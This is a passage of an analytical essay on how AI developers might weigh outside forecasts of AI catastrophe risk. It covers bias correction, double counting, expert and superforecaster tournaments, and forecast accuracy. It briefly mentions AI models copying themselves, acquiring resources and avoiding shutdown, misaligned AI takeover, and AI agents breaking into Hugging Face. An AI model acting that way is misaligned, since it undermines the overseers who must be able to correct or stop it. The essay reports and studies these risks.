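Suppose instead that the developer thinks it is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of −1.4, which would cut the odds to a quarter. The best correction on average is to add 0.7, which leaves the estimate either 0.7 too high or 0.7 too low, apart from noise. The squared bias is therefore still 0.49, and the best weight on the outsider is still 0.44. Without the correction, the average squared bias is (0 + 1.96)/2 = 0.98, and the best weight rises to 1.62/3.06, or 0.53.

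A developer that is unsure about its own bias has reason to listen to others, even if it doesn't know which way the bias runs. A company might think that its marketing leads it to exaggerate the danger about as often as its launch schedule leads it to understate the danger. It would have no reason to adjust its estimate up or down, but it should still give outsiders more weight than it would if it were sure it had no bias.

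### Errors on both sides

The model also assumes that insiders' errors are unrelated to outsiders' errors. But both groups read the same benchmark results and arguments, and may consult the same few AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that if many people consult a handful of models before judging, the variety of a large crowd could shrink to that of three to five models whose own errors may be correlated. If a company's staff and a panel both rely on a chatbot that underrates some danger, they may make the same error, which no choice of weights will fix.

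The coin-toss argument corresponds to the most extreme overlap, where the outsider makes every random error the insider makes and adds some more. In the example, they would share the insider's entire variance of 0.64, and the outsider would have a further 0.80 (1.44 − 0.64). If the insider is unbiased, the best weight on the outsider is zero, which is the argument's conclusion. But if the insider has an uncorrected bias of −0.7, the best weight is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.80), or 0.38. So even an outsider with no extra information can merit more than a third of the weight, because including their estimate reduces the effect of the insider's bias.

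When forecasters' evidence hardly overlaps, any average of their forecasts can be too close to 50 percent. Satopää gives the example of two doctors who each put the chance that a patient is healthy at 90 percent, one after seeing only an MRI scan and the other after seeing only a blood test. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident than either doctor, but every kind of average gives 90 percent.

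Suppose a company and an outside panel both start from a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. The company finds private evidence that multiplies the odds by five, and the panel finds separate evidence about governments that does the same. Each reports about 5 percent, so they appear to agree. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 25 to 99, or about a 20 percent chance. A company should therefore ask outsiders for their reasons as well as their numbers, since it can't tell from the numbers alone whether their evidence is new.

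### Counting an outside view twice

A developer's own estimate may already include what outsiders think. Suppose a company's safety team would put the risk at 1 percent on its own evidence, but reads the panel's forecast of 10 percent, gives it a weight of 0.44 and reports 2.8 percent. The board, unaware of this adjustment, combines the team's 2.8 percent with the panel's 10 percent, applies the 0.44 weight again and arrives at 5 percent. The panel has now received a total weight of 1 − 0.56², or 0.69, without any new evidence to justify the increase. If the threshold is near 5 percent, this mistake could decide whether the company releases the model.

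A company can also make the opposite mistake and count its own opinion twice. This happens when it treats a panel's lower forecast as independent support for its view, even though panelists read what companies publish about their safety tests and its reassurances may already have lowered the forecast. Both mistakes would be avoided if each side wrote down its estimate before seeing the other's, but the company would also need to know how much the panelists had relied on its publications.

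### How a developer could estimate its own bias

All these weights depend on how biased the developer is, and a biased developer will probably underestimate its own bias. The philosopher David Christensen discusses a principle for such cases, called Independence, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Under this principle, people should not rely on the reasoning behind their own answer to a question when they decide how much someone else's opinion on it should count.

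Under this principle, a company that puts the risk at 1 percent may not call a panel unreliable just because the panel put it at 10 percent. It may point out that the panelists spent less than an hour on the survey and have never seen the model, because both facts would hold whatever the true risk was. But it also has to count such facts against itself, for example that its employees own shares in the company and that a competitor is about to launch a product. A company could list these facts before anyone estimates the risk.

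Christensen compares the situation to a drug trial. The drug makes people bad at algebra without their noticing, and each participant has a 50 percent chance of having taken it. A participant who solves an algebra problem should be much less confident of the answer than usual, however clear-headed they feel. Somebody outside the trial solving the same problem has no such reason for doubt. Similarly, an engineer who owns shares in her company has a reason to distrust her own estimate, while a forecaster without shares doesn't have that reason to distrust his. Her feeling that she was fair is weak evidence that she was, because she would probably feel that way even if she were biased.

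The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that this can be unfair to whoever reasoned correctly. If the evidence really does support 1 percent and the panel has misread it, why should the company move at all? Christensen answers that the company reasoned well but then received more evidence, the panel's disagreement, which happened to be misleading. It is not irrational to take misleading evidence seriously. The company also can't use its own conclusion to check whether it was the side that reasoned well, whereas the panel's conclusion provides some check.

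Independence still allows people to stay confident in some disagreements. If two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45, each should take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. But someone who has reached $43 several times with a calculator can stay confident, because the friend is more likely to be joking or having a strange lapse than the calculation is to have gone wrong the same way every time. This reasoning would work for any total, so it doesn't assume that $43 is correct. A company could use it to defend a claim about how often its model failed a particular test, but the company has no equally reliable method for estimating the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Philosophers also disagree about the principle itself. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's wording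 but endorses a revised version.

A company could measure its bias by scoring its staff's forecasts on questions that resolve soon. Suppose staff say 50 times that there is a 10 percent chance that outside testers will find a serious flaw in a safeguard, and the testers find one 9 times. The observed rate is 18 percent, so the staff's odds were about half what they should have been, a bias of about −0.7. However, even if the staff were unbiased, testers would find nine or more flaws about 6 percent of the time by chance. The result is roughly consistent with any bias from zero to −1.4. In the geopolitical tournaments that Satopää and colleagues analyzed, forecasters answered between 87 and 191 questions in each comparison, and few companies will have that many resolved forecasts about their own safeguards.

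Feedback also doesn't guarantee that people correct their biases. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018) found widespread bias in analysts' forecasts of company earnings, although companies regularly publish their actual earnings, so anyone could measure the bias. Warning people about bias may not help much either. In the geopolitical tournaments, a tutorial that covered common biases made forecasters more accurate, but mainly by reducing their noise. People who worked alone overestimated the chance of change almost as much with the training as without it (0.45 versus 0.46 on the study's scale).

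A company that can't wait for outcomes could mix its test results with a competitor's and remove the names. If staff give lower estimates of the risk when they know that a model is their own, the difference measures their loyalty to the company. This test would not reveal a bias they share with the competitor's staff, such as a belief that releasing powerful models is generally safe. To look for that bias, the company would have to show the same results to people outside the industry.

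## Why experts and superforecasters disagree about AI catastrophe

People outside the industry may give a company estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe that differ by more than a factor of a hundred. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran two studies in which domain experts and superforecasters discussed the risks from AI for weeks or months. Neither side persuaded the other, so a developer has to understand why they disagree before it can decide how to use their estimates.

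### The 2022 tournament

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, planned the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with the psychologist Phil Tetlock after the COVID-19 pandemic began, when some people were claiming to have predicted such a disaster. Karger said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of such predictions. Many people relied on figures from a book by one philosopher, Toby Ord.

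The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute must have swapped the two counts, because it lists 80 superforecasters but reports AI forecasts from 88. The organizers had also picked 80 experts, which matches the corrected count.

From June to October 2022, the participants went through four stages:

1. They made forecasts alone.
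2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of other teams and could revise its own again.

Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. The organizers paid prizes to those whose comments their teammates found most useful, and set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. On the long-range questions, participants gave their own estimate and then, for a reward, predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

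Karger describes an experiment that tested reciprocal scoring, which pays people to predict superforecasters' answers, on 1,500 members of the public with questions that would soon resolve. People paid this way were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy itself, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But the method depends on the superforecasters being accurate, and nobody knows whether they are on questions about 2100. The institute's main long-range figures are participants' own estimates, and participants earned nothing for making them accurate.

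| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

These are medians, and they cover AI alone. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 6 percent for experts in all fields and 1 percent for superforecasters. (Karger at one point in the interview gives these as the figures for AI.)

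In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander writes that the project was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce good predictions that both groups could accept. That mostly didn't happen. Before any discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5 percent. By the end they were at 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The superforecasters had also moved slightly away from the experts' view. Karger thinks the experts may have become less worried because of news at the time rather than anything the superforecasters told them.

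### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out where they differ. The researchers recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptical of the danger. The worried participants were all domain experts, referred by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

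Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Besides extinction, this included a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

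Because the researchers recruited people who strongly disagreed, the gap is much wider than a company would find between a typical expert and a typical superforecaster. The study is more useful for learning what could change people's minds. Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, averaged over the possible answers, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical skeptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5 percent.

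The reason it would do so little is easiest to see on the skeptics' side. According to Karger, they gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. That would be a tenfold increase, but they would still be far below the worried group. And if METR found nothing of the kind, which they thought 99 percent likely, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09 percent:

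(0.1 − 0.01 × 1) / 0.99 = 0.09.

The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The questions most likely to change the worried participants' minds tended to concern research on making AI do what its developers intend, though whether major powers would go to war also ranked highly. The skeptics wanted to know whether lethal new technologies would appear and whether AI systems would be caught seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence about AI's general abilities and economic effects would have done little to change either group's mind. AI companies should therefore not expect impressive test scores for a new model to reduce disagreement among outsiders.

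Members of each group would also learn a lot from whether their peers in that group had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information. That may be reasonable, but it makes opinions within each group less independent.

### Whether more discussion would have helped

Alexander suggested that many participants in the tournament had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was not enough to absorb them. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, complained that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls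 instead of comment threads. Karger, who followed the debates as they happened, found some of them excellent, but others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

The 2023 study fixed several of these problems. It covered a single subject and used moderators and video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31, though many of the worried participants had probably thought about AI risk for years. Rosenberg and colleagues report that participants could summarize the other side's arguments well by the end, and call this moderate evidence against the idea that people disagree because they haven't engaged enough. Karger sees no sign that a thousand hours would have settled the disagreement when up to a hundred had not.

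The skeptics may not have fully understood the worried group's position. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the worried group began its account of its own position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The skeptics' account of that position left this point out.

Estimates of AI risk could depend heavily on whether a forecaster thinks catastrophe requires several things to go wrong or survival requires several things to go right. Suppose one person thinks a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3 percent. Another person thinks survival requires five things to go right, each with a 95 percent chance. The risk is then 1 minus 0.95 to the fifth power, or 23 percent. The second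 person sounds more optimistic about every step but ends up with a much higher estimate. The two won't resolve their disagreement if they argue only about whether a particular step should be 50 or 60 percent.

### Disagreement about timing

The skeptics also expected AI to become very capable. They gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88 percent. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked them, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

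The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. These estimates are close, but they cover more than extinction. Very bad outcomes also included a halving of the population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. Some of the apparent agreement may come from adding these outcomes rather than from the longer period.

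The tournament's figures for extinction alone suggest that the length of the forecast period matters. The AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. If the superforecasters simply considered AI much less dangerous in every decade, the ratio would have stayed about the same.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or something comparably transformative, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports the results for those who responded:

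| Chance of human extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption about general AI | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| By 2100, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |

The disagreement between experts and superforecasters shrinks only slightly when both assume the same arrival date for general AI, so most of it is not about when that AI will be built. It shrinks much more when the forecast period is extended by a century. Superforecasters seem to expect a longer interval than experts do between AI that can do people's jobs and AI that could kill everyone. The comparison is rough because the last two questions did not define extinction and fewer than 25 experts answered them.

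Superforecasters apparently expect society to absorb even very capable AI slowly, with regulation along the way. In the tournament, they expected advanced AI by 2060, not much later than the experts' forecast of 2046. But they gave a 2 or 3 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while AI experts gave 25 percent.

The skeptics' 0.12 percent mostly reflects a belief that there will be time to deal with the danger, so a company should not read it as an opinion that advanced AI is safe. A company that releases models quickly because skeptics are relaxed could use up the time they are counting on.

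### Base rates and arguments about AI

People who expect slow change usually start from base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the precedent that less intelligent species, such as large mammals, often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as humans did on most continents. The two groups disagreed about which part of history resembles the arrival of advanced AI.

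Experts and superforecasters agree where there is a good historical record. In the tournament, both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004 percent, so experts do not give high estimates for every risk. Superforecasters rated extinction from AI almost 90 times as likely as extinction from natural causes, so they had not dismissed the arguments about AI for lack of a precedent.

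The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary thought this was unavoidable, because somebody who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point out that it never has. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that such an argument isn't good enough. This second reader also suspected that worried people have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

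The reply makes a reasonable case for giving superforecasters more weight than their knowledge of AI would justify, but it assumes that their skill carries over to judging arguments about unprecedented events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions did not correlate with beliefs about long-range risk, so the most accurate short-range forecasters did not favor either side.

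Some of the disagreement may come from general outlook. Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. They may be pessimists, or they may have noticed that the risks are connected, for example because AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Karger says the tournament results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

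Karger and colleagues suggest that when no one will find out for decades whether a forecast was right, people may look mainly for evidence that confirms what they already think. As evidence, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. But people who sincerely believe that AI will improve exponentially would also forecast this way, since exponential growth looks almost flat at first. Superforecasters are also no more likely than experts to get feedback on a forecast for 2100, so their low forecasts may be biased in the same way.

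The choice of whether to take part probably affected the gap too, among superforecasters as well as experts. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined because they thought the experts were wrong. If many others declined for that reason, the superforecasters' median was too high and the true gap is wider than the one measured in the tournament.

### How wording changes the numbers

The tournament project included an experiment on how seeing the odds of rare events affects people's estimates. At first, the median member of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2 percent, between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'. After people saw the examples, the median was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

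People probably didn't learn that much about AI from a list of rare events. When the researchers later removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number left. They seem to have meant "extremely unlikely" and taken the figure from the examples. Readers of the institute's announcement also suspected that the question format had affected the answers, because the second version asked for odds instead of percentages. Someone who thinks in percentages may treat 1 percent as the smallest answer available.

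Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the actual figure of roughly one in 50,000. Her answers can be checked against records of deaths from stings, but nobody can check whether an example moved a forecast of extinction closer to the truth.

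As of the 2024 interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates a thousandfold.

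Question wording probably does not explain the gap between the groups, because both answered the same questions in the same format, and both gave very small numbers when they thought a risk was very small, as they did for asteroids. The wording could still have pushed both groups' estimates in the same direction. A developer can therefore trust the difference between the groups more than either group's estimate of the risk, which was 3 percent for AI experts and 0.38 percent for superforecasters.

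### Which group to trust

Karger sees a case for each group. Superforecasters have their track record, but experts may be the better guide if AI is changing the world so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it. He does not choose between them, and he warns against assuming that the truth lies in the middle. Both groups' estimates could be far too high if people are generally bad at estimating small probabilities, or too low if the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to join a four-month tournament.

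Participants' predictions of each other's forecasts are a small piece of evidence in the superforecasters' favor. The fifth of AI experts who did best at this task, called reciprocal scoring, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 12 percent for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts at the task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other. An expert who knows that group well may do well on the task and also have picked up its opinions.

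Some forecasters with strong records are much more worried than the superforecasters in the tournament. Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no other catastrophe comes first. In the discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a commenter notes that this is hard to compare with the tournament's 2.13 percent for an AI catastrophe, partly because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. But the commenter thinks the difference is large enough to suggest real disagreement. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site whose question was closer to the tournament's, was about 4 percent when Hadshar compared the figures.

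A developer therefore cannot treat the tournament's superforecasters as representative of skilled forecasters in general. Samotsvety may have attracted people who were already interested in AI risk, but superforecasters' habits and friendships may influence their forecasts too. Neither group's track record includes an event like the ones in dispute.

### The 2026 survey

The panel's figures in the opening example come from its ninth survey, which closed on June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe in nearly the same words as in the tournament. The full set of answers also covers 2030.

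| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's experts gave slow progress an average probability of 28 percent. Together with the 23 percent chance of rapid progress, that leaves 49 percent for something in between. If the risk by 2100 in that middle case is 2 to 10 percent, the overall risk is 4 to 8 percent. This estimate is rough because it combines averages and medians from different surveys. It is still lower than the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI had improved faster than most of them expected. The most likely explanation is that the panel includes economists and policy specialists, and that the tournament attracted more people who were already worried. A company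 that quotes "the experts" can therefore get quite different numbers depending on who was counted as an expert.

The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for the catastrophe, so it does not show whether superforecasters have moved closer to the experts since 2022. It does give both groups' estimates for a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the median member of the public at 35 percent.

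In 2022, superforecasters doubted that harm from AI would reach an enormous scale, though they were not complacent about AI in general. The reasons panel members wrote in 2026 show the same division. Some expected smaller disasters to act as warnings, leading governments to require protection before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Others were less confident that there would be enough time. The two groups had the same median forecast for one kind of government response, a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

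The ninth survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind. In 2023, skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory, and the attack is closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen by then.

### Averaging 20 percent and 0.12 percent

A company might try to get a single outside view by averaging the two groups in the 2023 study. The ordinary average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is 10 percent. Averaging log-odds, which gave sensible results for noisy estimates, is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

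√(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7 percent.

A company that refuses to release new models if it thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe exceeds 5 percent would stop under the first method and go ahead under the second.

The right way to combine the forecasts depends on why the groups disagree. If they were making noisy estimates of the same thing, with errors as likely to double the odds as to halve them, the log-odds average would be appropriate. If one group has roughly the right picture of the world and the other has the wrong one, the company should weight each group's probability by how likely that group is to be right. If it is equally confident in both groups, the result is the ordinary average of 10 percent.

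The evidence favors different starting assumptions over noise as the explanation for the disagreement. Different assumptions would leave nearly all the skeptics on one side and the worried participants on the other after weeks of discussion, but noise would not. Nothing in the study implies that a company must be equally confident in the worried group's estimate of 20 percent and the skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent. If it thinks the worried group is 20 percent likely to be right, its own estimate is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.12, or 4.1 percent. If it thinks the worried group is only 5 percent likely to be right, its estimate is still 1.1 percent, about nine times the skeptics' figure. A company therefore has to be very sure that the worried group is wrong to adopt an estimate close to the skeptics'.

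Another weakness of the log-odds average is that it depends heavily on how small the smallest forecasts are. If the skeptics had said 0.012 percent instead of 0.12 percent, the ordinary average would still be 10 percent, but the log-odds average would fall from 1.7 to 0.5 percent. The experiment with the public suggests that a change in wording can easily move such small numbers by a factor of ten.

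Using the median of a combined panel would be worse, because the result would depend on who declined to join. If everyone gave their own group's median, a panel with 12 worried members and 11 skeptics would have a median of 20 percent. Replacing one worried member with a skeptic would lower it to 0.12 percent.

The choice of averaging method matters less when the two groups' forecasts are closer together. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the tournament's experts gave a probability of 12 percent and its superforecasters gave 2.13 percent. The ordinary average of these forecasts is 7.1 percent, and the log-odds average is 5.2 percent.

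Karger advises checking whether a decision would be the same under each group's estimate instead of combining the estimates. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting whenever the risk of an existential catastrophe is above 0.05 percent. Both groups' estimates are above that threshold, so the company can stop arguing about which group is right. If the safeguard is worth adopting only when the risk is above 5 percent, the two estimates lead to different decisions, and the company should admit that its choice depends on which group it believes.

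Experts and superforecasters may agree on more decisions than the gap between their forecasts suggests. One skeptic in the 2023 study considered a 1 percent risk high, and another thought a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity justified the same policies as a 25 percent chance. When the tournament's organizers asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. These answers concern charity and research, and participants gave up nothing by choosing AI, so the answers do not show that superforecasters would support delaying a profitable model.

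A developer can also combine the groups' reasoning with evidence that only it has. The company that built a model may be the first to learn whether it can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If careful tests showed that it could, the company would already know that the skeptics thought such a finding would put the risk at about 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. It could take that into account without publishing the tests or waiting for another survey. If the tests found no such ability, the skeptics' estimate would hardly change, because they already expected that result.

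## How accurate outside forecasts of AI have been

A company unsure whether to trust the worried forecasters or the skeptical ones can at least check how their earlier forecasts turned out. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved. Those 38 questions covered AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons.

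Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for high-school students). AI did better on all four than most participants had expected.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
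|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The product of the experts' four probabilities is 65 times the product of the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence in the experts' favor if the four questions were independent. But better language models raised the scores on all four, so the results together may be little stronger as evidence than a single result. A typical single result favors the experts by a factor of about 3.

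The experts may also have done better on AI simply because people expect more from a technology they work on, rather than through insight. The same tendency would have made them less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

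Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have slightly outperformed the assumption of no change, but it did not outperform the trend. The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A company could easily check any forecast of test scores or costs against a trend line, but there is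 no trend line for AI catastrophes.

Participants may have underestimated AI partly because they expected investment to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of spending on AI training with estimates from Epoch AI, a research organization. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year and experts by 6 to 20 percent, while Epoch estimated 34 to 91 percent. Spending doubles in about seven years if it grows by 10 percent a year, and in about a year and a half if it grows by 60 percent.

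### Accuracy and estimates of long-range risk

The tournament gives no support for a company adopting the long-range risk estimates of people who forecast well in the short run. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Participants who worried about AI were about as accurate as everyone else, so a company cannot dismiss them as bad forecasters, nor can worried researchers dismiss skeptics as generally out of touch with reality. Giving extra weight to the most accurate participants would probably change the company's estimate of the risk very little.

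The test could have missed a modest relationship, so the finding does not prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-range risk. With 169 participants, a true correlation has to be about 0.21 to have an 80 percent chance of reaching statistical significance. Among the 30 or so AI experts alone, it would have to be about 0.5. If half of the variation in accuracy scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, and a study of this size would miss it more often than not.

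The scores also cover many subjects, so someone who did well on hydrogen prices and badly on AI could get an average score, although a company would care mainly about the AI questions. On the four AI tests, the experts did better than the superforecasters and were also more worried. This is weak evidence for the more worried view, because it comes from one comparison between two groups on four closely related questions.

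The largest gap is between forecasting two or three years ahead and forecasting to 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-range proxies for long-range outcomes are hard to find. Long-range forecasts can eventually be scored. *Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts about national borders and nuclear powers that specialists made in 1988 and 1997, but some of those questions did not resolve until 2022.

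The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and will at least test forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who expected rapid progress did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 people, most of whom the website AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three quarters thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that machines able to do every job better than people would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

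| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
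| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for the five tests were good on the whole, partly because of their timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before that and about 10 percent above it afterward. Forecasters did worse on revenue. They gave ranges they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer, but only 58 percent of the ranges did.

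The survey is another hint that people can be equally accurate about the short run and still disagree about the long run. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 scored about the same on the five tests as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be chance.

The LEAP panel's record is worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's late-2025 forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and to reach 33 percent only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent shortly after the survey closed.

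A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the next four models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The expert forecast of 14 percent amounted to about two problems, so it was off by about three. With so few problems, a score of 33 percent is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12 to 62 percent. The forecast was still too low, because the question asked for the highest score, but the result doesn't show that AI had made five years of progress in a few weeks.

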